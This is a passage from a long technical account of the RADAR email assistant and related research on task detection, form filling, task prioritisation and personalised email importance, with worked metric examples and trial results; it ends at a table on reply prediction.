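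Because the program checked for each type separately, it could give one message several labels or none. But it could not detect two tasks of the same type in one message. If Martha had asked for changes to both John Doe's number and Bob's, RADAR would have created one task, and Alice would have had to notice the other.

### High accuracy on rare tasks

Freed and colleagues report that the classifiers were at least 90 per cent accurate for every type of task, while their macro-average F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the different types, was only 0.67. The gap is what one would expect if most types of task were rare. Suppose that Alice receives 100 messages and RADAR looks for three types of task:

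| Task type | Real cases | Found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website correction | 30 | 27 | 3 | 94% | 0.90 |
| Room booking | 10 | 7 | 3 | 94% | 0.70 |
| Progress report | 2 | 1 | 2 | 97% | 0.40 |

The macro-average is 0.67 here too, although accuracy never falls below 94 per cent. Accuracy is highest for progress reports, where the program misses one of the two requests and raises two false alarms. Accuracy also counts the 96 other messages that the program correctly leaves alone.

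A macro-average counts progress reports as heavily as website corrections, which is sensible if missing a report would have serious consequences but rather harsh if it would matter little. A micro-average instead pools all the cases before calculating the score. In the example it would be 0.82, because the program does best on the most common tasks. Freed and colleagues give a micro-average of 0.84 for a later use of RADAR's technology, which sorted more than 6,500 trouble reports about US Navy F/A-18 aircraft by the kind of work they required. This figure is not comparable with the 0.67 macro-average.

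In a later test on 123 emails with a total of 102 correct task labels, RADAR found 47 of the labels and added six wrong ones, giving a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.46. It had to decide whether each of eight task types applied to each email, and it got 94 per cent of these 984 decisions right, compared with the 90 per cent it would have got right by applying no labels.

Faulring and colleagues tuned the classifier to favour precision over recall. The people in the test were new to the work and might not have recognised a wrong label, so false alarms could have wasted their time. The developers thought that experienced staff, who can dismiss a false alarm quickly, might do better with higher recall. Faulring, Myers and colleagues (2010) report in *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload* that novices scored 37 per cent better with help from RADAR's agents, even though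 the classifier found fewer than half the labels.

### Choosing and filling in the form

A component called the Virtual Information Officer (VIO) handled requests like Martha's. It used boosted decision trees to rank the forms that might fit a request. A decision tree sorts messages by a series of tests on their words, and boosting adds trees that concentrate on the messages earlier ones got wrong. Freed and colleagues measured the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right form is first, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on, then averages the points. A system that put the right form first four times out of five and second the rest of the time would score 0.90. VIO scored above 0.90 on finding the right form and above 0.85 on finding the right record.

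For the fields, VIO used a conditional random field, a model that labels the words of a message in sequence and takes neighbouring words into account. Results ranged from perfect to useless across fields, mainly because some had many more training examples than others.

After finding "555-1212", the program also has to determine what to do with it. Cohen, Minkov and Tomasic (2005), in *Learning to Understand Web Site Update Requests*, worked on this before VIO. Their program gave each name or number a role. In Martha's message, "John Doe" identifies the record, "555-1212" is a new value, and "Martha" is irrelevant. The program used clues such as the nearest verb and preposition before the item, and whether a possessive followed it. Small differences in wording could change what had to be deleted, since "delete the extension for Dan Smith" refers to a phone number, whereas "delete the entry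 for Dan Smith" refers to his whole record.

Cohen and colleagues tested the program on 617 requests that about 20 people had written from pictures of some 30 tasks. For 79 per cent of the requests, the user would have received the right form, though perhaps with mistakes in it. The program handled 40 per cent without errors. This lower figure is to be expected, because every decision about a request has to be right. If a request needed five independent decisions, each right 90 per cent of the time, all five would be right only 59 per cent of the time.

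They also checked whether the program had learned only the habits of these 20 writers. Most results fell only slightly when they tested it on writers who were not in its training data, but some fell sharply when the tasks were new. F1 for recognising a request to delete a whole record was 0.93 in the ordinary test, 0.93 with new writers and 0.75 with new tasks. For identifying requests about a phone number, the figures were 0.93, 0.93 and 0.08. The program's performance depended much more on training with the same kind of task than on training with the same writer, so most of what it had learned was specific to the webmaster's job.

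### Turning completed forms into training labels

To train an extractor, an expert usually marks details such as names and phone numbers in hundreds of messages. VIO instead got its labels from the forms users completed anyway. Tomasic, Simmons and Zimmerman (2007), in *Learning Information Intent via Observation*, call this process "domestication" because it converts "wild labels", the values on the finished form, into labels a learning program can use.

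Suppose VIO fills in Martha's own number, taken from her signature, and Alice replaces it with 555-1212. When Alice submits the form, VIO compares each value on it with short stretches of the message and labels the closest match, if it is close enough. It labels "555-1212" as a phone number, "John" as a first name and "Doe" as a last name. The form also shows Doe's office and email address, but VIO creates no labels for these because the message doesn't mention them. The choices of form and record also become labels.

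Freed and colleagues say the labels come from the user's repairs. In the fuller account by Tomasic and colleagues, the labels come from every value on the submitted form, so a suggestion that Alice leaves unchanged also becomes a training example. This gives VIO many more examples, but if Alice overlooks a mistake and presses Submit, VIO learns the mistake. Their experiment could not show how serious this would be, because the person who processed the requests completed every form correctly.

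The VIO researchers used 234 requests from a professional webmaster's saved mail, with the names changed. On the 195 requests set aside for training, the automatic labels agreed closely with hand-added labels (F1 0.95). Agreement was lower for office phone numbers (0.76) because the form system reformatted numbers like "412.555.1212", so they no longer matched the message. VIO would also miss a date written as "next Monday" in the message and "4/17/06" in the form.

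With these labels, VIO could usually extract a common type of value after about 30 examples. On the remaining 39 requests, it found 88 per cent of the email addresses and 44 per cent of the office phone numbers, and all its suggestions for both were correct. It found no fax numbers, having had only nine examples to learn from. If Alice received one fax number a month, VIO would need two and a half years to collect 30 examples.

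More examples did not always help. VIO had 44 examples of personal web addresses and still found none in the test. It trained a separate extractor for each field on the form, so an organisation's web address counted as a negative example for the personal one, and vice versa. Each extractor therefore had evidence that most web addresses were wrong for its field.

VIO also learned patterns specific to the office where it was used. For example, one man sent the webmaster many requests about other people, so the name in his signature rarely appeared on the completed forms. VIO soon learned not to extract it. This helped with his usual requests, but VIO could miss his name when he wanted his own details changed.

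### The cost of a wrong suggestion

VIO offered a suggestion only when it was fairly confident, and otherwise left the field for the user to fill in. This preference for precision over recall helps when wrong suggestions are slow to fix. In an invented example, filling in a field by hand takes Alice 10 seconds, approving a correct suggestion takes 2, and repairing a wrong one takes 25, because she has to notice it, go back to the message, clear the field and type the right value. Compared with having no assistant, a correct suggestion saves her 8 seconds, a wrong one wastes 15, and a missing one makes no difference.

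If the messages contained enough information for VIO to fill in 100 fields, a cautious version might make 50 suggestions, with 48 correct, and a less cautious version might make 90, with 70 correct.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 48 × 8 − 2 × 15 = 354 seconds |
| Eager | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 70 × 8 − 20 × 15 = 260 seconds |

The eager version has the better F1 but saves Alice less time. With these numbers, a suggestion saves time on average only if its probability *p* of being right satisfies 8*p* > 15(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed about 0.65.

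The conclusion depends on repairs taking longer than filling in an empty field, not just longer than approving a suggestion. If Alice could overwrite a wrong value in the same 10 seconds that an empty field would take, wrong suggestions would take her no extra time and VIO should guess every time. These figures also assume that she catches every error. A wrong number on a public website could do far more harm than the loss of 15 seconds, which would be a reason for even greater caution.

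VIO itself used the opposite setting to find John Doe's record. For this step, Tomasic and colleagues ran a second version of the extractors, tuned to favour recall. If an extractor misses his name, the program has nothing to look up, but a false name will probably match nobody in the database and do no harm. Alice never saw these extra guesses. People processed requests in an average of 17 per cent less time with VIO than with ordinary forms, without a significant increase in errors.

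### What to do next and what to leave out

Once RADAR had found Alice's tasks, a group of components called the Multitask Coordination Assistant (MCA) advised her on how to complete them. It was meant for deadlines one to eight hours away.

The Task Prioritizer suggested an order for the tasks. To train it, experts worked through the two-hour test used to evaluate RADAR, in which the user takes over the organisation of a conference. The MCA observed their actions without giving advice. The experts used three sets of emails, none of which appeared in the actual evaluation. A form of Bayesian classifier learned from their actions which tasks tended to come before others in a given situation, and a simple vote then ranked the tasks still waiting.

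The experts knew, for instance, that an organiser should enter all the corrections to room details before running the program that builds the conference schedule, because each run takes time and money. They also knew that a new schedule means changing the catering and equipment orders, which can take 20 to 30 minutes. The MCA added such "expected" tasks to the plan before they arose, so that a novice would leave time for them. It marked some tasks as critical, and warned the user if she started one much earlier than the experts had, had not started one by the time most experts had, or did the critical tasks out of order. She could ignore the warnings. If she worked more slowly than the experts, the MCA lengthened its time estimates for her remaining tasks.

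The Task Prioritizer learned what Freed and colleagues call "task ordering preferences" from experts, so that other people could work more like them. These were therefore not preferences in PTIME's sense. Faulring and colleagues expected the MCA to keep learning from its user in a real office. It would then have had to distinguish a way of working that suits the user from a novice's mistake, even though both look like departures from what the experts did.

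The Attention Manager learned productive sequences of work, tracked the user's progress and alerted her when she was neglecting an important, urgent task. It tried to hold these alerts until she was between tasks, so an alert could come late if she was in the middle of a long one. If Alice is spending an hour on a progress report, she may not learn until she finishes it that she has lost her conference rooms.

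When there was too much to do in the time left, the Task Shedding Advisor suggested what to skip and what to do less thoroughly. Varakantham and Smith (2008), in *Linear-Relaxation Techniques for Task Management in Uncertain Settings*, start from a given order of tasks and look for the cuts that preserve the most quality. Suppose that Alice has 60 minutes left and 80 minutes of work:

- rebuilding the schedule takes 40 minutes and is worth 50 points;
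- a full progress report takes 20 minutes and is worth 20 points, but a ten-minute version would earn 17;
- ten website corrections take two minutes each and are worth 1 point each.

She can finish in time either by dropping the corrections, which earns 70 points, or by writing the short report and making five corrections, which earns 72. Real cases are harder because nobody knows exactly how long each task will take. Varakantham and Smith used linear relaxation, which replaces a difficult optimisation problem with a simpler linear one, and their methods significantly outperformed others they adapted from earlier research.

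The quality of such advice depends on how accurate the points are. Outside evaluators decided what counted in the RADAR test, but in Alice's office someone would have to know how much she or her boss minded a thin report.

In RADAR, email triage meant finding tasks and putting them in order. The term often refers to sorting messages by how much they matter to the recipient, which is a different learning problem. If Alice's oldest friend sent her news but no request, the message would create no task, so the MCA would have no advice about it, however much Alice wanted to read it.

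### Recovering from mistakes

Since RADAR missed many tasks and got some wrong, its designers had to make mistakes easy to find and cheap to undo. They began by watching office workers who regularly received requests by email. These workers saved up related requests and did them together, so that they had to log in to each system only once. RADAR's main screen, the action list, let users do the same by sorting tasks by type. (The designers had meant to call the items tasks, but "action" worked better with the people who tried early versions.)

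Below the tasks, the action list showed the messages in which RADAR had found no task, each with its opening words, so a user could often spot a missed task without opening the message. She could then add the task herself, and she could delete any task that RADAR had created by mistake. A separate table listed messages that seemed to call for some action when RADAR could not confidently identify which one. This directed the user's attention to them without assigning a label that might be wrong. Another table listed the tasks RADAR advised skipping, in case she disagreed.

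When Alice opened a task, the email appeared beside the form. The form showed the old value of every field, put a thick border around any field that had changed, and offered a button to restore the original value. RADAR highlighted the words in the email that it had used for its suggestions, and when Alice pointed at a suggestion, it marked the words that suggestion came from. If RADAR had put Martha's number in the form, Alice would see at once that the number came from the signature. Highlighting also helped her find omissions, because a request for a second change that RADAR had missed would not be highlighted.

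RADAR's agents could prepare work in private, but as a rule they could not do anything that other people or systems would see until the user approved it. Faulring and colleagues wanted to avoid mistakes that might embarrass the user or leak private information. The user therefore had to check and submit every correction, including kinds that RADAR had already handled correctly many times.

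## Did learning help RADAR's users, and was what it learned personal?

RADAR's trials gave a much clearer result than PTIME's. People repeatedly did better work with a copy of RADAR that had learned than with one that had not. But other people had trained the program, and each user worked with it for only two hours. The improvement is therefore good evidence that RADAR learned how to do a job, but it hardly shows that RADAR learned what a particular user wanted.

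### Taking over somebody else's conference

Freed and colleagues asked recruits to take over a fictional academic conference from its organiser, Blake Randal, who could no longer do the job. The four-day conference had more than 130 talks and posters. Blake had left some of the work unfinished, and his inbox held 119 messages. Some contained specific requests, such as correcting a misspelt name on the website. Others only implied a task. In response to news that a speaker would arrive late, for example, the recruit had to move the session and post the new schedule. Other messages were irrelevant, and one was about a crisis, such as the loss of a block of rooms where Blake had already scheduled sessions.

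According to Faulring and colleagues, the researchers considered using people's own email but decided against it because workloads differ so much that comparisons would have been difficult, and because they would have had to protect the privacy of everyone who had written to the participants. Undergraduate English students wrote the messages instead. Steinfeld and colleagues report that they worked from story outlines, gave some characters distinct personalities, and let natural errors into their writing. The researchers also added two academic buildings and a hotel to a modified Carnegie Mellon campus, so that recruits who knew the real campus would have less of an advantage.

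The recruits had no relevant experience and had never heard of RADAR. They spent about two hours learning the scenario, the scoring and the software, then two hours working. Outside evaluators designed the messages and the scoring so that the RADAR team could not build the program around particular test items. Scores ran from 0 to 1. The conference schedule counted for two-thirds of the score, and the website and a progress briefing to the conference chair counted for a sixth each, with deductions for faults such as overspending. Part of the recruits' pay depended on the same goals. In an early version of the test, a recruit could earn up to $20 extra, including $12 for a workable schedule.

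One group used ordinary office software. A second group also had a human assistant, drawn at random from ten members of the experiment team, who shared the work and reminded the recruit of urgent tasks. A third group used RADAR untrained, and a fourth used it after a period of simulated use in which it could learn.

### What training added

Freed and colleagues report these average scores for the project's second and third years:

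| Group | Year 2: people | Year 2: score | Year 3: people | Year 3: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 18 | 0.402 | 31 | 0.409 |
| Ordinary software and a human assistant | – | – | 20 | 0.525 |
| Untrained RADAR | 18 | 0.509 | 42 | 0.534 |
| Trained RADAR | 18 | 0.630 | 32 | 0.705 |

The gain from learning is the trained score minus the untrained one. It was 0.630 − 0.509 = 0.121 in year 2 and 0.705 − 0.534 = 0.171 in year 3, a rise of 41 per cent. The researchers had predicted that the gain would grow through improvements to the software rather than longer training.

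In year 3, learning accounted for 58 per cent of trained RADAR's lead over ordinary software. The rest came from features that needed no training, such as a program that could rebuild the conference schedule automatically. These features also complicate the comparison with the human assistants, who had to work with a spreadsheet. Trained RADAR did much better than the assistants, but untrained RADAR also did about as well as they did. Nobody in the trial had both RADAR and a human assistant.

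The 41 per cent is a rough figure. Freed and colleagues give a t-ratio of 2.9 for the rise of 0.050, meaning the rise was 2.9 times its standard error. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.016 to 0.084, so the gain from learning clearly grew, but perhaps by much less or much more than 41 per cent.

Other results from year 2 also give different starting points. In a test with 95 people, Steinfeld and colleagues found a gain from learning of 0.099. In *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007), Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues applied a revised scoring formula to that test and obtained 0.113. The rise to 0.171 would be 73 per cent from the first figure and 51 per cent from the second.

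That test also had two procedural weaknesses. Everyone in a session, up to 15 people, used the same software, so the 32 users of trained RADAR may have come from as few as three sessions. An unusually good session would have raised many scores at once, but the usual significance tests assume that each person's score is independent. Also, when the experimenters doubted someone's fluency in English, the outside evaluator looked at that person's results before deciding whether to include them, which could have introduced some bias. Neither problem seems large enough to explain gains of this size in successive years.

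In the fourth evaluation, in August 2008, all three groups used RADAR. Faulring and colleagues report that the 23 people whose copy had learned nothing scored 0.550. The 28 people with every learned component except the Multitask Coordination Assistant (MCA), which advised users on the order of their tasks, scored 0.706. Another 28 people, who also had the MCA, scored 0.754.

The often-quoted 37 per cent improvement is from untrained RADAR (0.550) to trained RADAR (0.754). It does not measure how much better people did with RADAR than with Outlook and Excel. In year 3 that difference was 72 per cent. Faulring and colleagues also report that people made about a quarter as many errors with the agents' help.

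The MCA raised the average score by 0.048, compared with 0.156 for the other learned components, but it particularly helped people who were struggling. Nobody who had it fell as far behind their group as several people did without it, and the standard deviation of scores was 44 per cent lower. Of the 28 people who had the MCA, 25 beat the average of the group without it.

### What users thought of it

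Users did not always notice that RADAR had helped them. After the test, they rated 28 statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). In the year 2 test with 95 people, Steinfeld and colleagues found that users rated ordinary software easier to use, averaging 3.6 against 4.6 for both trained and untrained RADAR. The averages for usefulness were 3.2 for ordinary software, 3.4 for trained RADAR and 4.0 for untrained RADAR, and only the difference between ordinary software and untrained RADAR was significant. Although the users of trained RADAR had done the best work, they were not significantly more confident about it than the other users were about theirs.

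The researchers were not surprised, because this version of RADAR had known usability flaws. It was built into Outlook, which limited what they could do with the interface. They had also included two statements, "The software was assisting me" and "I was assisting the software", to find out who seemed to be working for whom. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

*Survey measures for evaluation of cognitive assistants* (Steinfeld, Quinones and colleagues, 2007) describes how the team used the survey to evaluate two releases of RADAR. Freed and colleagues report a much more favourable overall result. RADAR's users were more confident than users of ordinary software that they had done well, found the tasks easier and felt more absorbed in the work. They also thought, correctly, that they had got more done. But because the comparison was with ordinary software, better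 screens and automatic scheduling could have pleased users as much as the learning did.

The 2008 survey separates these more clearly, because everyone used some version of RADAR. *Success of an Agent-Assisted System that Reduces Email Overload* (Faulring, Myers and Steinfeld, 2009) reports that people found the test significantly harder when they did not have help from both the email classifier and the MCA.

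None of the 28 statements in the year 2 survey was about whether RADAR had learned about its user. The closest was "The software did exactly what I wanted it to do", and a user could agree with that just because the form for changing a room worked.

### Whose knowledge RADAR had learned

The users in these trials were strangers to the junior project members and experts who had trained RADAR, so the trainers' personal habits cannot explain the gain. If an expert liked to begin with website corrections because they helped her settle into work, advice based on that habit would not raise a stranger's score, and might lower it, unless that order also happened to be efficient. RADAR's gain must therefore have come mostly from what the two groups had in common, which was the conference and whatever is true of office workers in general.

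The year 2 gain fits this explanation. Steinfeld and colleagues found that most of it came from building the conference schedule and publishing it on the website. One component had learned facts about rooms by asking for them. Another had learned how the fictional people who had reserved rooms, rather than the user, responded to requests to give up their rooms. A third, Workflow by Example, had learned to make many website changes at once from a file. Anybody who took over from Blake could use this knowledge immediately.

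The scoring could not have rewarded much personal learning, because it set the same priorities for everybody. If a user running the conference cared most about getting the speakers' names right, an assistant that learned this would put name corrections at the top of her list. She would be pleased, but she would probably get a lower score, because the whole website counted for only a sixth of the score and the schedule for two-thirds.

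Something like this may have happened with the briefing. In the same year 2 test, 56 per cent of people with untrained RADAR wrote one, but only 28 per cent of those with trained RADAR did. Steinfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how people chose to divide their time. Some may have misjudged how long the other work would take, while others may have thought the chair could wait. An assistant learning from its user would have to distinguish these two reasons, but users lost the same points for either.

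In one small exception to the use of other people's knowledge, the MCA adjusted its time estimates to the user's own pace. This was personal information, but about her speed, not her preferences. The adjustment can explain only part of the MCA's 0.048, because the MCA also supplied the experts' order of work and their judgement of which tasks were critical.

RADAR's users differed in ways it might have learned. Faulring and colleagues observed that people varied widely in how much of the agents' advice they followed. For example, one user, Daniel, might want to know what to do next after every task, while another, Alice, might look at the suggested schedule once and then make her own plan. A personal assistant could learn to interrupt Daniel more often than Alice. But no group in the 2008 test used a copy of RADAR that had learned such preferences from earlier work with the same user, so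 the test could not show whether this learning would help.

Freed and colleagues modelled RADAR on a trusted assistant who reads the boss's mail, but the human assistants in their trial were strangers to the recruits they helped, too. An assistant who had worked for her boss for ten years would know which meetings the boss would rather miss but hasn't said so. RADAR did better than the assistants in the trial, but that does not suggest that it could compete with a long-serving assistant on that sort of knowledge.

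The recruits were also novices, and much of what RADAR had learned was what an experienced organiser already knows. If Blake had recovered and used RADAR himself, he would still have saved time on forms, but he would have needed the experts' advice less. For someone who knows the job well, personal preferences may make up more of what an assistant has left to learn.

### The case for learning each user separately

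Freed and colleagues thought RADAR had to learn what counts as a task separately for each user, because people's responsibilities differ. They also describe the MCA as using the learned preferences of specific users.

The argument about responsibilities is sound, but it depends on users having different responsibilities, and everyone in the trial had the same job, Blake's. One classifier, trained by other people, could therefore serve them all. This evidence suggests that a program needs separate training for each job, but that two people in the same job could share that training.

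In practice, this may still mean training the program for each person, because few office workers have exactly the same responsibilities. Alice might look after meeting rooms, the website and a visitors' budget, a combination no colleague has, so her own email would be the obvious place to learn her job. The program would then learn her preferences and her job from the same examples, and good results would not show how much it had learned of each.

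Researchers could separate them by comparing a user's own copy with a colleague's, a test that would have suited PTIME. They would need several people in the same job, each with a copy that had learned from its owner for a few months. The score would have to allow for each person's priorities, or it would penalise Alice for her concern about names.

RADAR's test could not be used this way. About 400 people took part in the four major evaluations, but the recruitment rules reported by Steinfeld and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part before. This was sensible, because someone who already knew the conference would have had an unfair advantage, but it meant that RADAR never had a second session with the same user in which to apply what it had learned from her in the first.

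The trial also did not show whether people would put up with RADAR while it was still learning, which Freed and colleagues call perhaps the biggest unknown. Recruits received either a trained copy, which was already past its weak early period, or an untrained one that they had to use for only two hours, for pay.

In the year 2 survey, people with untrained RADAR rated their software as less useful than people with ordinary software rated theirs, even though they had scored a little higher. This gives some reason for concern, because someone who felt that way at work could go back to Outlook after a morning, leaving RADAR with no more examples to learn from. The team was therefore looking for ways to shorten training, give better help early on, and change how RADAR worked with its user as it became more competent.

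### Trouble reports in the Navy

The US Navy put RADAR's email technology to practical use in a job that required no knowledge of a particular user. The software that Freed and colleagues had developed to detect tasks in email became part of trouble-report processing in the Navy's Automated Maintenance Environment for the F/A-18 fighter aircraft.

The program sorted more than 6,500 reports from two months by kind of work (F1 0.84) and gave each one a priority from 1 to 5 (micro-average F1 0.72). If each report had exactly one correct priority and the program assigned it exactly one, the micro-average F1 equals the share of reports given the right priority, which means RADAR's technology got about 1,800 of the 6,500 wrong. The F1 score counts all these errors equally, although giving a report a 2 instead of a 1 would usually do less harm than giving it a 5.

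Freed and colleagues write that this performance seemed likely to make report handling more efficient, and that it led to the technology's rapid integration into operational Navy systems. The figures measure how well the program sorted reports, not how much time the staff saved. The Navy had thousands of reports about one kind of work, far more examples than Alice could provide from her own inbox in two months. The organisation also determined a report's correct priority, so it would stay the same if one member of staff went on leave and another took over.

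## Can an assistant learn which messages matter to one person?

An ordinary inbox has no common standard of priority like the one the Navy set for its trouble reports. Suppose an email says that the caterer for next week's visitors has raised her prices. Alice, Bob and Chris would all agree that it is about the visit, but only Alice, who is paying for the lunch, has to see it today. Bob is just giving a talk, so he could skip it. Chris would have cared last month, when he was running the visit.

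An assistant can't judge importance from the words of a message alone. *Intelligent Email* (Dredze, Brooks and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a message headed "Visiting client schedule" that goes to Merrick, with a copy to Tahlia. Merrick needs to reply and Tahlia probably doesn't, although both received the same text. Timing matters too. *Activity Recognition in TaskTracer and CALO* (Dietterich, Keiser and colleagues, 2009) gives a median of 18 minutes between interruptions for office workers, and a median of 11.4 minutes to return to the interrupted work. Alice might welcome a message at lunchtime, but if the same message arrives at ten, she may lose a good part of the morning.

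Training data for importance is also harder to get. A stranger can tell whether an email asks for a room, which is why other people could train RADAR to detect tasks. Only Alice can say how much a message matters to her, and she may not want to label hundreds of messages or let researchers read her mail. The Enron collection, a public set of about 250,000 emails from some 150 of the company's employees, was a standard resource for email research, but it does not record how important the messages were to their recipients.

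### Learning from 150 labelled messages

In 2009 Yoo, Yang and colleagues, in *Mining Social Networks for Personalized Email Prioritization*, tried to learn importance from each person's judgements. They recruited 25 people, mostly from Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, and asked each to label at least 400 messages in a month on a five-level scale from "absolutely non-important" to "most important". Only seven people labelled more than 200 messages, and only three reached 400. If most language researchers and their colleagues would not label this many messages when asked, ordinary email users are unlikely to do it unprompted.

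The researchers trained a separate model for each of the seven people, on up to 150 of that person's labelled messages. They did not train any model on another person's mail, because they thought a practical system could not count on access to it. The basic model used the words of a message and the addresses of its sender and recipients. Five support vector machines, one for each level of importance, scored the message, and the model predicted the level with the highest score.

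With so few labels, many new messages come from senders whose mail the user has never labelled. Yoo and colleagues therefore mapped who wrote to whom in each person's mail, which requires no labels, and described each of the user's contacts by their place in this network.

The program first divides the contacts into clusters. If many of the shortest paths between people run through one link, that link probably joins two separate groups, so the program removes such links until the network breaks apart. If Alice has labelled several of Bob's messages as important, and a new sender, Eve, belongs to Bob's cluster, that is some evidence that Eve's first message is important too. The program also uses seven measures of how central each contact is, such as how many different people write to the contact and how often the contact connects people who do not write to each other directly.

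Finally, the program spread the labels themselves through the network. For each level of importance, it gave an initial weight to the people who had received messages with that label. It then passed some of this weight from each person to the people he or she wrote to, and repeated the step until the weights settled at

*y* = β*C*′*y* + (1 − β)*y*₁,

where *y*₁ holds the initial weights, *C*′ gives the share of each person's weight that goes to each of the others, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the network counts.

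Suppose that Alice labels one message "most important" and that Bob is its only other recipient. Suppose also that the network excludes Alice, and that Bob and Martha write only to each other. At the "most important" level, Bob starts with a weight of 1 and Martha with 0. With β = 0.5, the weights settle at 2/3 for Bob and 1/3 for Martha, even though Alice has never labelled any of Martha's messages.

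Yoo and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average number of levels between the predicted label and the true one. It runs from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over training sets of different sizes.

| | Words and addresses only | With network features | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user counts equally | 0.851 | 0.745 | 12% |
| Each message counts equally | 0.776 | 0.591 | 24% |

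Yoo and colleagues report reductions of 14 and 31 per cent, but they divided the improvement by the new error instead of the old one. The larger reduction also mostly reflects one person's messages, which made up 1,600 of the 2,875 in the test. The smaller reduction, which is 12 per cent when measured against the old error, is the better guide to how much the method would help somebody else.

The network features reduced the number of labelled messages needed. With them, 40 labelled messages gave an average error of 0.787 across the seven users, slightly better than the basic model's 0.799 with 150. The centrality measures helped most, producing about nine-tenths of the total improvement on their own, and spreading the labels through the network helped least.

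An error of 0.7 is harder to judge. A program that called every message "neutral" would have an error of 1.2 if the five labels were equally common, and a much lower one if most messages were neutral. The researchers compared their method only with the basic model, so the results don't show how much either one improved on a constant answer. They also split each person's mail at random into training and test messages, which can put messages from the same conversation in both sets. This makes the test easier than daily use, where a program has to learn from old messages and predict the labels of new ones.

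Another complication is that five separate classifiers don't account for the order of the labels, in which "important" is closer to "most important" than to "absolutely non-important". Regression does, because it predicts a number. *Modeling personalized email prioritization* (Yoo, Yang and Carbonell, 2011) covered both kinds of approach.

The study contains some evidence that people differ in what makes a message important. For one user, a message's importance was closely related to how tightly knit the sender's circle was, but hardly at all to how many people the sender corresponded with. For another, the number of people who wrote to the sender was highly informative. The researchers never tried one user's model on another user's mail because their own rules forbade it, so the results don't show how much worse a user would have done with someone else's model.

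This work does not seem to have been part of the RADAR assistant that people used in the conference trials. The 2009 paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming RADAR, and Freed and colleagues describe no component that ranks messages by importance. But the two projects shared researchers. Shinjae Yoo worked with Michael Freed, the lead author of the RADAR overview, on *Using Semantic Features to Improve Task Identification in Email Messages* (Yoo, Gates and colleagues, 2008), which addressed the shortage of training data for detecting tasks. Jaime Carbonell, who joined Yoo and Yang for the 2011 paper, also co-wrote the overview.

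### Which project a message belongs to

An assistant can avoid asking Alice to label messages if it can infer what matters to her from her other work. If she has spent all morning on the visitors' budget, the caterer's message is more likely to matter to her now than one about next year's website.

TaskTracer, a system from Oregon State University whose developers also worked on CALO, tracked this kind of context. Users defined their own tasks, such as writing a particular paper or teaching a particular course, and told the program which one they were working on. It then linked every file, web page and message they opened to that task. However, users often forgot to tell it when they switched. *A hybrid learning system for recognizing user tasks from desktop activities* (2006), by Shen, Li and colleagues, introduced TaskPredictor to identify the current task automatically, with one component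 for general desktop activity and another for email.

The desktop component used the words in the title of the current window and in the file's location or web address. A simple Bayesian classifier estimated how familiar this combination of words was. If the combination was familiar enough, a support vector machine predicted the task. Otherwise the program made no prediction, because its developers thought a wrong guess would annoy users more than no guess.

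Shen (2009), in *Activity Recognition in Desktop Environments*, gives results for two professors, who had defined 96 and 81 tasks. The program predicted each day's tasks using data from the days before. It could reach 80 per cent accuracy by making predictions for only 10 per cent of one professor's windows and 20 per cent of the other's. Even this coverage is useful, because people open many windows while working on one task and the program only needs to recognise one of them. Errors rose suddenly when a professor started a new task, because the program had few examples of it and the professor was often copying material from files that belonged to old tasks.

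Email gives a program more evidence, because the people on a message are often a good clue to the project. *Automatically classifying emails into activities* (Dredze, Lau and Kushmerick, 2006) describes methods that compare the people on a new message with those already involved in an activity. One method, SimSubset, calculates the share of people on the message who have already appeared in the activity. If a message involves Bob, Chris and Martha, and only Bob and Chris have taken part in planning a visit, the message scores 2/3 for that activity.

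Keiser and Dietterich (2009), in *Evaluating Online Text Classification Algorithms for Email Prediction in TaskTracer*, tested six learning methods on almost 21,000 messages that Dietterich had received and tagged by project. The 380 projects ranged in size from a single message to about 2,500. The methods processed the messages in order of arrival and learned the correct tag after each prediction. The best method could tag 72 per cent of the messages with 90 per cent precision. It would therefore tag about 15,000 messages, some 1,500 of them wrongly, and leave nearly 6,000 for the user to sort.

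Adding words from the message body did not always help. One of the two best methods was more accurate when it used only the subject line and the people involved. Keiser and Dietterich had also noticed that the predictor already in use sometimes had a "favorite class of the day", a project to which it assigned message after message while the user kept correcting it. Some of the methods they tested were much less prone to this, but the tests used only one user's mail, so they can't show which method would work best for other people.

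Even perfect tags wouldn't show how important a message is. A message about the visitors' budget has the same tag whether the visit is tomorrow or was last year. Alice's current task is better evidence of what matters now, but people don't always work on what matters most to them. She may be tidying the website to put off the budget. If the program then held back budget messages as irrelevant to her current task, it would help her neglect the more important work.

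### Which messages need a reply

Replies seem to be more direct evidence of importance. If Alice always answers her boss within an hour and never answers the newsletter, a program could learn a lot from that without asking her.

Dredze and colleagues, working at the University of Pennsylvania with DARPA funding, found that actual replies made very poor training labels. People's behaviour was erratic and often differed from what they thought they should have done. Someone with too much email will fail to answer messages that she knows need a reply. A program trained on her behaviour would learn to treat those messages as not needing one, so it would be least reliable for the people who most need help with email overload.

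The researchers therefore had four users label their own mail by hand, 2,391 messages in all, about a third of which needed a reply. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the words of each message, signs of a request such as question marks, and what they called relational features, which describe the user's relationship to the message and its sender. These included whether the user was only copied on the message, whether the sender was in her address book, and whether she often replied to that person.

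With 80 per cent of each user's messages used for training and the rest for testing, the average F1 was 0.67. A set of simple rules, which looked for question marks, words such as "urgent" and senders in the address book, scored 0.52. If a third of the messages need a reply, flagging every one would score almost as well, with a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50.

The team also trained a classifier on three of the users and tested it on the fourth. For this test, they kept the relational features and the signs of a request but left out the words and specific addresses.

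| User | F1 after training on her or his own mail | F1 after training on the other three users' mail |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Jarvis | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Merrick | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Tahlia | 0.77 | 0.67 |

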